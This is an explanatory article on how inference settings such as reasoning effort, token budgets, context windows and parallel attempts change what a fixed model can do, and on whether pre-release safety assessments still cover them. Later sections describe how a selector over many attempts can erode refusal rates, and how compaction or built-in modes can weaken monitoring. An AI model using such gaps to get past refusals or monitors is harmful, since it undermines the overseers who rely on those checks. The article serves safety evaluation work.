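# Capability changes from inference settings without new model weights

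## Settings that change what a fixed model can do

A large language model is a computer program whose abilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference. Whoever runs the model chooses how long it may reason, how much text it can take in at once, how many tries it gets, and how many bits the hardware uses for each number. These settings are called the inference configuration. Changing them leaves the weights the same but can make the model clearly better or worse at a task, including dangerous tasks such as breaking into a computer network or planning work on a pathogen.

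Developers of the most capable models test for such dangers before release. Each test runs the model under one configuration, and developers keep adjusting configurations long after testing ends.

### From weights to an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes through the weights. Each pass takes computation, so a model that writes 5,000 tokens of working before the same 500-token answer uses roughly eleven times as much.

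Reasoning models use that extra computation because their developers train them to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1 that September, reports that accuracy on a mathematics exam rises steadily with more training and with more time spent thinking during use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites research suggesting that ten times more inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times more compute in pre-training, the first stage of training. Inference has been a main source of better performance since.

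### What a developer assesses before release

The assessment starts with capability tests, in which evaluators give the model tasks such as exploiting a software flaw, troubleshooting a laboratory protocol or carrying out a piece of AI research without help. They compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's framework requires more protection. Some frameworks add an alert threshold, a lower test result indicating that the model may be near the capability threshold.

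The results determine how strong the safeguards have to be. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (separate models that screen inputs and outputs), monitoring, and rules about who gets access. Evaluators also attack the safeguards to see whether they hold. The developer then reports the outcome in a system card, which Google calls a model card. For example, before releasing an early version of o1, OpenAI ran safety tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) under its Preparedness Framework and published the details in a system card. The ordinary benchmark scores in the o1 announcement come from the maximal test-time compute setting unless it notes otherwise. Readers also need to know the compute setting used for a safety test, because scores from a low setting and the highest one support different conclusions about the same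 weights.

### The settings one by one

Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. Asked to fix a bug, a model at low effort might read only the file named in the error message and propose a change. At the highest effort, it might read the whole project, try several fixes and run the tests after each. OpenAI's developer guide lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", though a given model may not support all of them. Anthropic's *Effort*, the equivalent guide for Claude models, lists five. Anthropic's setting affects every token the model writes, including calls to outside tools, so a lower level also means fewer actions. Anthropic describes effort as a behavioural signal, not a strict budget, because a model at a low level still thinks about hard problems, only less. The same label can also mean different amounts of thinking on different models, as "high"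 does on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so an assessment that reports only "tested at high effort" doesn't show how many tokens the model used.

A token budget is the most tokens a model may use on one task. It can be a hard cap, which cuts the model off. OpenAI's cap on output counts hidden reasoning along with visible text, so a model can run out while still thinking and return nothing. A budget can also be advisory. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives an example in which a model gets 100,000 tokens to check some code for security problems and sees a running countdown. It uses 9,000 tokens on thinking and two tool calls, 4,000 on reading the results and 6,000 on writing its report, which leaves 81,000. If the budget is plainly too small for the task, the model may decline it or stop early with a partial result. An evaluator who set the budget too low could easily mistake this for a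 lack of ability or the effect of a safeguard.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own reasoning and answer. A window of 200,000 tokens holds about 500 pages. A software project of 600,000 tokens is too large for that window but fits in the million-token windows of many current models. A larger window does not guarantee better work. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect called "context rot".

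Compaction gets around the context window's limit by replacing the earlier parts of a long run with a summary. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools over many steps, can then continue past the point where its window would have filled, though it has only the summary as a record of what it did at the start. A developer can therefore lengthen a run without enlarging the window. A less visible setting controls whether the model's reasoning from earlier turns stays in its context. OpenAI's older models drop this reasoning by default, while its GPT-5.6 models keep it.

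Sampling is the rule for picking the next token from the model's probabilities. Its best-known control is temperature, T, which raises each probability pᵢ to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%, which makes the output more predictable. Raising it to 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%, which makes the output more varied. Two other controls remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

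Serving precision is the number of bits the hardware uses to store the model's numbers and compute with them. Lowering it is called quantization. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. But 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest available value. This slightly changes the model's calculations and can make it somewhat less capable. Quantization also makes each token cheaper to generate, so the same budget can cover longer runs or more attempts.

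Parallel test-time compute means running several attempts at one task and then combining them or choosing among them. Evaluators use pass@k to mean the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Pass@k doesn't measure whether the successful attempt can be identified. Someone trying to break into a server learns immediately which attempt worked, but someone with ten draft plans may not know which is sound. When the right answer isn't obvious, software can take a vote or rank the candidates. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, OpenAI's o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64, and 93% when a learned scoring function, a second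 trained component besides o1, ranked 1,000.

Voting, compaction and tool use depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, repeats calls and handles its outputs. A scaffold can change as easily as a setting, and the two often change together.

### Who controls them

The settings a person can change depend on how they reach the model. Programmers who send requests through an application programming interface (API) can change many settings themselves, while people who use a chat app get a menu with a few choices.

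| Setting | What an API user can choose | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | One of the levels on offer | Which levels exist, how much thinking each one buys, the default |
| Token budget | A cap or an advisory budget | The largest cap allowed |
| Context window | What to put in it, and often when to compact | Its maximum size in each product |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p and top-k on some models | Whether those controls are open at all |
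| Serving precision | Usually nothing | The number of bits |
| Parallel attempts | As many as the user will pay for, within rate limits | Built-in modes that spend more compute on one answer |

Someone who downloads a model with open weights controls the whole table, serving precision included.

The settings that users can change vary over time. Temperature was long a standard control for API users, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any request that sets it to something other than the default. Gemini 3 still lets users change it, although Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* strongly recommends the default of 1.0. One model can also have different limits in different products. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists Claude Opus 4.6 with a context window of 500,000 tokens in chat, a million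 in the coding tool Claude Code and 200,000 in Cowork. An assessment of Opus 4.6 would therefore have to name the product for readers to know which limit applied.

Settings on the developer's side can change without users noticing, and occasionally without the developer noticing either. According to OpenAI's *Update on thinking time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT* (2026), the company lowered the Standard and Light thinking times on 10 January 2026 and accidentally lowered the Extended one too. It trimmed Standard again on 3 February and restored Extended the next day, after 25 days at the wrong level. OpenAI says it periodically adjusts default thinking times.

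On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from Claude Code sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model no longer had its earlier reasons for what it was doing. The change passed code review and automated tests, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* acknowledges that the company's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Both this mistake and the earlier one made the models weaker, so neither raised a question about dangerous capability. A mistake that made a model more capable would be harder to catch, because few users would complain about it.

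### Maximums, defaults and new weights

Raising a setting's maximum lets users do something none could do before, while changing its default only affects what most people get without choosing. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. It explained the change in a dialog inside the product and let users select other levels with a command. Users complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. High effort had remained available throughout, but most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

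Changes to a model's maximum setting and changes to its default affect different risks. The maximum matters most when assessing how much the model could help an attacker, because someone intent on misuse will look for the highest setting. The default governs most ordinary use and the accidents that happen in it. The two settings can be far apart. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, GPT-5.1 does no reasoning by default but supports high effort on request. Tests of GPT-5.1 at its default would have measured much less than the model could do.

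On 30 March 2026, Anthropic raised the output limit for batch requests to 300,000 tokens on two existing models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both released the month before. The million-token context window on the same models had been available in beta since their launch, so general availability on 13 March did not raise the maximum. However, users no longer had to opt in, and Anthropic also ended the surcharge on long requests (*1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*), so far more people could afford to use the larger window.

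All of these change only the settings, but many releases change the weights as well. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* announced a new model, a new "xhigh" effort level and a higher default in Claude Code on the same day. With Claude Opus 5.5, the default dropped one level, to medium, but the model tends to think more per turn than its predecessor did at any given level, as Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains. New weights normally bring a new assessment, which can also cover the new settings. But if a score rises after a mixed release, comparing it with the old model's score cannot show how much of the gain came from training and how much from the settings.

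In 2024, OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and entered the resulting model in the International Olympiad in Informatics. For each problem, the system sampled many candidate programs and submitted the 50 that looked best. It scored 213 points. Submitting 50 at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection method added 57 points without changing the weights.

A change of settings involves no new training run that would prompt a fresh assessment. A developer raising a limit on a model it has already assessed therefore has to decide whether the earlier tests still describe what people will be able to do with the model, or whether the new configuration needs its own tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that test results should never have been single numbers. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats a model's capability as a curve of its score against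 the compute it may use, so a test that stops while the curve is still rising gives only a lower bound. This conflicts with the habit of treating the trained model as the thing to assess. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* observes that rules built on training compute aim to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and that rules which also depend on how someone runs a model are harder to write.

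## Does the first assessment already cover the new setting?

A developer's earlier test results cover a new setting if the original tests pushed the model at least as hard as anyone can push it now. To find out, the developer has to check, in order, whether the weights are unchanged, whether the new maximum is above the tested range, whether outsiders could already reach that maximum, and whether the safeguards still work at that level. The developer needs a good record of the first tests to answer all four questions.

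### The test record

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. It uses "evaluation protocol" to mean everything evaluators do in a test, from choosing the tasks to setting up the model and scoring its answers. Evaluators who adjust the protocol as they go should record what they changed, why, and how the results changed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, calls for the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the methods used to draw out the model's best performance, the number of runs, and any results under other conditions.

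Adding the settings that can change after release gives a minimum record:

| Item | What to write down | The new setting goes beyond the tests if |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version tested | The product runs any other weights |
| Reasoning effort | The level, and the tokens the model used at that level | The model now uses more tokens on the same tasks |
| Tokens per call | The cap on one call, hidden reasoning included | The cap is higher |
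| Tokens per task | The cap, and the count at which each run first succeeded | The cap is higher and scores were still rising at the old one |
| Context limit | The window size, and when compaction starts | The model can take in more at once or keep going for longer |
| Attempts | Runs per task, answers allowed in each, and any feedback | The mode makes more attempts or combines them differently |
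| Scaffold | Tools, prompts, time limits, and how it picks an answer | It adds tools or picks better |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p and top-k | Users can choose values outside the tested range |
| Serving precision | Bits per weight during the tests | The product uses a different number of bits |
| Safeguards | Which ones were active | One is missing or sees less of the model's work |

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from AISI, reports the settings used in its main tests. Anthropic's models ran at "xhigh" effort and OpenAI's at "high", with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call and 5 to 30 million tokens per task, depending on the benchmark. Compaction started when the context passed 130,000 tokens. Each model attempted every task five times without feedback on whether its answers were right and five times with it,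 and could submit up to 999 answers per run. Readers can use these numbers to tell whether most new settings are above or below those tested.

Like Anthropic's, Google's effort labels change meaning between models. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google changed the "high" thinking level to behave like a lighter version of its Deep Think mode, according to the newsletter item *Gemini update adds a new reasoning tier*. The same model name can also refer to different versions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card mostly reported tests of an earlier version than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* lists the versions tested and warns that the production model may perform differently because of system updates, final parameters or the system prompt.

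Many older records will have gaps, because consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge", as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* put it in early 2026. If the record omits the token budget, nobody can show that a larger budget falls inside the tested range, so the safe course is to treat it as untested.

Evaluators can use detailed logs to estimate results for lower budgets without running the model again. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replayed finished attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, under a cap of $0.80 each and counted any attempt that exceeded the cap as a failure. The results are approximate because a model that can see a small budget may plan differently from the start. Evaluators also can't use logs of short runs to determine what the model would have done with ten times as many tokens.

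### Are the weights unchanged?

A mode's name doesn't show whether the first assessment still covers it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) described Deep Think as an optional setting that improves problem-solving at inference time. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026) explains that after Google upgraded the mode in February 2026, it ran on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because Google still called it Gemini 3 Deep Think, Mowshowitz and others had taken it for Gemini 3 Pro with a better scaffold.

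On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% and the first Deep Think scored 45.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, and the upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6%. Most of the upgrade's improvement therefore came from new weights, which need a new assessment whatever the developer names the product.

A mode can also add weights without changing the main model. The scoring function that ranked o1's thousand answers on the AIME was a separate trained component, and a parallel mode may contain something similar. Outsiders often can't tell whether it does. Parv Mahajan and Andy Wang's *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a post about OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, originally left open whether Pro was a separate model, a scaffold or a further-trained version of GPT-5.4 Thinking. They later concluded that it was probably a scaffold. Developers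 can prevent this uncertainty by stating what the mode is. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, for example, describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute.

### Is the new maximum above the tested range?

Results from a more capable configuration can also cover a less capable one. For example, Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the safety results for Gemini 3 Pro, because Flash is less capable and Pro had not reached any of Google's capability thresholds. The same reasoning applies to different settings of a single model, so tests that let a model use 30 million tokens per task normally cover a product that caps it at 10 million.

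It is harder to tell whether the first assessment covers a parallel mode. Suppose evaluators ran each task five times and kept the results separate. The share of tasks the model solved at least once is the ceiling for the score of any mode that makes five such attempts and picks one, because no selection method can find a correct answer among five wrong ones. If every attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, that ceiling is 83%. Readers can't see this if the record gives only the average score of 30%. The ceiling does not apply if the mode makes twenty attempts or merges several into a new answer.

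The setting that uses the most compute isn't always the most capable. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports cyber tests with and without Deep Think. Google found no sign that Deep Think made the model more capable, even at high levels of inference, and the mode did considerably worse once cost was taken into account. OpenAI's o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses much more compute on each answer, scored far below ordinary o3 on LiveBench's agentic coding tests, according to a benchmark organiser quoted in Mowshowitz's *o3 turns pro* (2025). Developers therefore have to find the strongest setting separately for each kind of danger.

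### Could users already build it?

When a new mode goes beyond the tested range, a developer can argue that it adds no new risk because users could have built it themselves. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made this argument in February 2026, after Google was criticized for releasing the upgraded Deep Think without safety results. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Brown says the critics were missing the point because a model's intelligence depends on how much inference compute it gets, so anyone willing to build a scaffold that used even more compute could already go far beyond Deep Think. Most safety frameworks date from around 2023, before extra thinking time improved performance much, but by 2026 GPT-5.2 performed very differently at low and extra-high effort on the hardest tests.

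Brown proposes measuring what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of inference and a really good scaffold. If developers routinely did that, releasing Deep Think would probably have made little difference to safety compared with Gemini 3 Pro, except that casual users would find a good scaffold easier to get. This argument justifies not testing the mode only if somebody has already tested the model with that much compute. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Brown likewise calls for safety frameworks that account for realistic high-compute use. Deep Think also turned out to be a poor example, because the upgrade came with new weights that nobody outside Google could have had.

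For o3-pro, OpenAI referred readers to the o3 system card because the underlying model was the same. A commenter on Mahajan and Wang's post reads this as a general position that a model shown to be safe even inside a malicious user's scaffold is also safe inside OpenAI's. OpenAI hasn't stated the position that broadly. For GPT-5, however, it treated the results for gpt-5-thinking as "strong proxies" for the pro version, but still ran biological tests on the pro version because the model was near a capability threshold and parallel compute could raise some scores.

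The opposing view is that a safety assessment should cover the product people use. When OpenAI released o3-pro without its own system card, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that the point of calling it a *system* card is that "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He suspected that o3-pro was in the same risk category as o3 and wasn't very worried about it. But he thought that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would barely differ, it should have said so, since careless habits become more dangerous as models improve.

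Mowshowitz also accepted that o3-pro might not need its own card, provided that OpenAI explained why. It could say that the o3 tests had already covered higher inference costs, or that its safety team had tested o3-pro and found no important difference. It could also say that a mode limited to $200-a-month subscribers didn't count as a release, though Mowshowitz thought this was a bad argument. He guessed that the second explanation was true, but wanted OpenAI to publish o3-pro's results next to o3's.

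So the critics were objecting that outsiders couldn't tell which of these three reasons applied, not claiming that o3-pro was dangerous. Only the first reason depends on Brown's argument, and a test record like the one above would be enough to check it.

### How far the argument goes

Brown's argument is strongest when users control everything the new mode does. Open weights give them that control, and an API gives them most of it for repeated attempts. Some o3 users preferred to run the attempts themselves. *o3 turns pro* recommends running parallel queries in the chat app rather than paying about ten times o3's API price for o3-pro, and quotes a user who found twenty o3 prompts better than one o3-pro answer except on some very advanced problems. In a break-in, success is obvious, so even a crude loop of repeated attempts gets most of the benefit.

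Brown's argument is weaker when the developer's mode uses information that users can't see. OpenAI's API hides the model's reasoning, so an outsider can't copy a mode that compares complete reasoning traces. The commenter who described OpenAI's position suggests working around this by asking the ordinary model the same question many times, having it summarise its reasoning in each answer, and getting a model to choose the best. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model choosing among answers closed much of the gap between a typical answer and the best one on some benchmarks. That is some evidence that this kind of selection works, but it doesn't show that a home-made scaffold would match a commercial mode. A developer relying on Brown's argument could test this by running both on the same dangerous tasks.

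Cost and convenience mainly affect how many people can use a capability. According to *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, the first Gemini 3 Deep Think cost 100 times as much to run as Gemini 3 Pro and gained 14 points on ARC-AGI-2. A well-funded group could have spent that money, but it would have needed to work out how to spend it well, which Mowshowitz considers a large part of the cost. A subscriber to Google's top plan only has to select the mode in the app. Brown's argument therefore holds up better for a skilled, well-funded attacker than for a casual one, and assessors have to specify which they mean.

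The argument fails for settings that only the developer controls. A model with a 200,000-token window can't read a million tokens at once, however many times it is called, and summarising the text to make it fit loses detail. A mode can also change several limits at once. One user quoted in *o3 turns pro* reported that o3-pro in ChatGPT accepted about 150,000 tokens one day, around three times as many as regular o3, but rejected the same queries as too long the next day. If the report is right, repeated o3 queries in the same app could not have reproduced everything o3-pro could do on the first day.

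Some developers also keep stronger versions to themselves. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that "specialized versions" of the mode achieved gold-medal results at mathematics and programming championships. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* tested the publicly available version. If Google later opened a specialised version to everyone, it could not assume that users already had access to an equivalent.

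If the first assessment used a low budget, the argument may be correct without being reassuring. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million, and scores rose by about 12 percentage points on average across six models. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models they examined were still improving at the largest budget tested. If a developer stopped at a typical budget and users could go further, the extra capability was available from the first release but unmeasured. A new mode that uses it adds little risk, but the developer still doesn't know how much risk there already was.

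### When to test near the maximum

Both positions require developers to test near the maximum, but at different times. Mowshowitz argued that if users could already build a scaffold as good as Google's, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with that kind of scaffold when it first released the model. If Google's scaffold was appreciably better, he wrote, it needed its own tests.

Testing at the first release is better for safety, since the developer can learn what a determined user could do and strengthen the safeguards before anyone has access. But evaluators have to guess which scaffolds people will build. They can't test a method that somebody invents six months later, and their guesses get worse the longer a model stays in use. Testing when the mode launches removes the guesswork, but it may come months after skilled users have built their own version.

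A developer can do most of the assessment at the start. Google's full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro focused on Deep Think, so the results cover the mode as it stood in February 2026. According to *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google introduced Deep Think alongside the ordinary model at the launch of Gemini 3 but gave safety testers access before subscribers. Either approach leaves the smaller task of checking later whether a new mode adds anything that neither the evaluators nor the users had before.

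### Do the safeguards still work?

A model's capability can stay within the tested range while the safeguards around it get weaker. Mahajan and Wang thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI already ran protections such as classifiers for chemical, biological and similar dangers. Their reasoning holds only if those protections work as well in the new mode as in the old one.

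A refusal rate measured on single attempts may not hold when a model makes several attempts and a selector picks one. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give about a 40% chance of at least one harmful answer, and a selector that favors complete, detailed responses would tend to choose that answer over the refusals. Real attempts at the same request are likely to resemble each other, so the true figure could be much lower. Evaluators can measure the actual rate by sending harmful requests to the complete system, including the selector.

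A new setting could make monitoring weaker or stronger. If a user builds a parallel mode out of a hundred calls, the developer's software can flag the hundred similar requests on the account. A built-in mode does the same work in a single request, which leaves no such pattern to flag. But the developer can screen every hidden attempt in a built-in mode, as long as its classifiers check all of them and not just the final answer. Compaction can also weaken monitoring of long runs, because a monitor that reads only the current context gets a summary of the early steps, and that summary may omit a step that should have been flagged.

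These checks need a record of which safeguards were active in each original test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that reporting only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Capability tests run without safeguards may fully cover a new mode, but they provide no evidence that its refusals, classifiers and monitoring work, so the developer would still have to test those.

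## Measuring the effect of longer reasoning and larger token budgets

Longer reasoning and larger token budgets both let a model do more serial work, which means using more tokens on one attempt instead of making several. Suppose a model is trying to break into a test server. With a small budget, it might scan the server, try one exploit and run out of tokens when the exploit fails. With ten times as many tokens, it could read the error message, realize it had guessed the wrong software version, plan another way in and check the new exploit before using it. According to AISI, the extra tokens seem to help most where a model can test its own work, as in programming and hacking, and may help less where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy.

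Most experiments vary either the effort level or the token budget and hold the other fixed, so an assessor needs different evidence for each.

### How evaluators draw a capability curve

Evaluators can draw a capability curve by running the model with one large token budget and recording how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its score. If run i scores sᵢ and first reaches that score after κᵢ tokens, its score at a budget of t tokens is sᵢ when t ≥ κᵢ and zero otherwise. The capability curve is the average of these scores over all runs at each budget.

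For example, suppose a model attempts a task five times. It succeeds after 2 million, 6 million and 20 million tokens in three runs and never succeeds in the other two. Its success rate is 20% with a budget of 2 million tokens, 40% with 6 million and 60% with 20 million. Evaluators who stopped every run at 5 million tokens would have reported 20%.

The slope at the end of the curve helps show whether the budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the cap from the score at the cap and divide by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, which gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 60% to 63% over the last doubling, the model is still gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase, so 63% is only a lower bound. They treat a curve as flat when the gain is below one point. Even a flat curve doesn't prove the model has reached its limit, because a cap on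 turns, a timeout or a poor scaffold can also keep the score from rising.

A curve that credits a run for any right answer can never fall as the token budget grows, because the run keeps the credit even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. This scoring suits a break-in better than a laboratory plan, whose user may have to rely on the version the model settles on. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most of their benchmarks. Scores fell furthest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse.

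Few published scores come with enough detail to place them on a curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including system cards, papers and leaderboards, and 69% gave no token limit.

### AISI's tests on seven benchmarks

The main experiment tested each of six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI results for ten models on one cyber benchmark and five models on another.

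All the main runs used compaction and the same simple scaffold, in which the model reasons, uses a tool if it has one, reads the result and repeats. After each answer, the scaffold prompted the model to refine it or try something substantially different. In the five runs per task without feedback, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. The five runs with feedback ended at the first fully correct answer. On HealthBench, the feedback was a partial score. To avoid wasting tokens, a separate model stopped any run that produced three or more equivalent answers in a row. In the cyber runs, also five per task, the model was always told when it had succeeded.

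| Benchmark | Tasks | Token cap per run | Average gain beyond the typical published budget | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 (jobs in a computer terminal) | 86 | 10 million | 1.3 points beyond 7.3 million | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 30 million | 0.3 points beyond 16 million | Some, with no clear pattern |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 10 million | 11.7 points beyond 1 million | Mostly the newer ones |
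| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 5 million | 11.9 points beyond 64,000 | Two of six at most |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 10 million | 0.3 points beyond 16,000 | None |
| Capture-the-flag (short hacking exercises) | 71 | 50 million | Not calculated | All ten |
| The Last Ones (a simulated attack on a company network) | 1, with 32 steps | 100 million | Not calculated | Three of five |

The software benchmarks look almost flat in this table, but AISI's blog post on the same research reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on them by about 25%. The figures differ because the researchers estimate that published TerminalBench tests allow about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, and the table counts only the gain beyond the top of that range. On similar tasks, a developer that raises its cap to 10 million tokens should therefore expect a large gain if it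 first tested at 1 million, but very little if it first tested at 7 million.

The averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam hide wide differences between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. HealthBench scores barely improved, but this is weak evidence that longer work can't help with medicine or biology. The models may have lacked the knowledge to do better, or the grading may not have been able to detect improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes HealthBench as approaching a noise ceiling for the most capable models, which would make it a poor test of further gains.

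Some runs also stopped long before the cap. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model repeated its answers. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs used up the whole budget. An evaluator who finds a flat curve should check why the runs ended. If the model kept submitting the same answer, a larger budget alone won't help, but a scaffold that prompts it to try new approaches might.

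Letting models answer again raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The gain from the first answer to the best ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 25 points with feedback on whether their answers were right and 9 without it. Feedback made a smaller difference on SWE-Bench Pro and no clear difference to success on the other three. Assessors should decide whether to include feedback based on the danger they are testing for. Tests of hacking should include it, but correcting a model's plan for making a pathogen after every mistake would overstate what a novice could get.

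With large token budgets, newer models generally solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently. On the capture-the-flag exercises, they also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving. A budget large enough to measure an older model's best performance may therefore be too small for a newer one.

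### Cyber tasks and time horizons

Cyber tasks provide the strongest evidence that tests with low token budgets miss dangerous capabilities. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short cyber tasks only once the budget passed 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. A longer task, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

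In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported on tests the institute ran with Irregular, a security company. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, raising the budget to 100 million tokens would add another 5.4 points, and raising it to 200 million would add 5.4 more.

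Success rates can't keep rising with token budgets forever, since they can't exceed 100%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off past some number of tokens in every release period it examines. In AISI's cyber tests, most models' performance hadn't levelled off within the token budget, so AISI could show that the levelling-off point was above that budget but couldn't locate it.

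The runs were cheap compared with the harm a successful attack could do. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular capped runs at 1,000 turns, and they cost from under $1 on easy challenges to almost $100 on a few of the hardest. A full evaluation costs more because it needs many tasks and several runs of each. At $10 a run, testing one model five times on 71 tasks would cost about $3,550.

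Irregular also proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Ten runs at $10 each with two successes cost $50 per success. This figure should be high at small budgets, where almost every run fails, then fall as more runs succeed, and rise again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that would fail anyway. The lowest point shows roughly what an efficient attacker would pay per success, but not the most that a determined attacker could achieve. An assessor concerned with rare but severe attacks therefore still has to test larger budgets.

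AISI lists three limitations of the March results. They cover only cyber tasks, they can't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and the samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate success rates exactly.

Token budgets also change estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. At 80% reliability, AISI's estimate for the most capable models rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rises from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The upward trend in AISI's estimates over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

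The 14-hour figure is much less certain than it looks because it extends a fitted curve beyond the available tasks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The post explains that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI keeps the low cap to make models comparable over time and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. The resulting horizon is useful for tracking progress, but it isn't a safe basis for deciding whether a product with a larger budget stays below a capability threshold.

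### Do larger tasks simply need more tokens?

A model may use more tokens because its task is longer, just as a person would need more time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that people often confuse this with inference scaling, a term he uses only for spending more on the same task to succeed more often. If a model costs ten times as much to run on a task that would take a human ten times as long, its cost as a share of the human's stays the same. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models completing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost.

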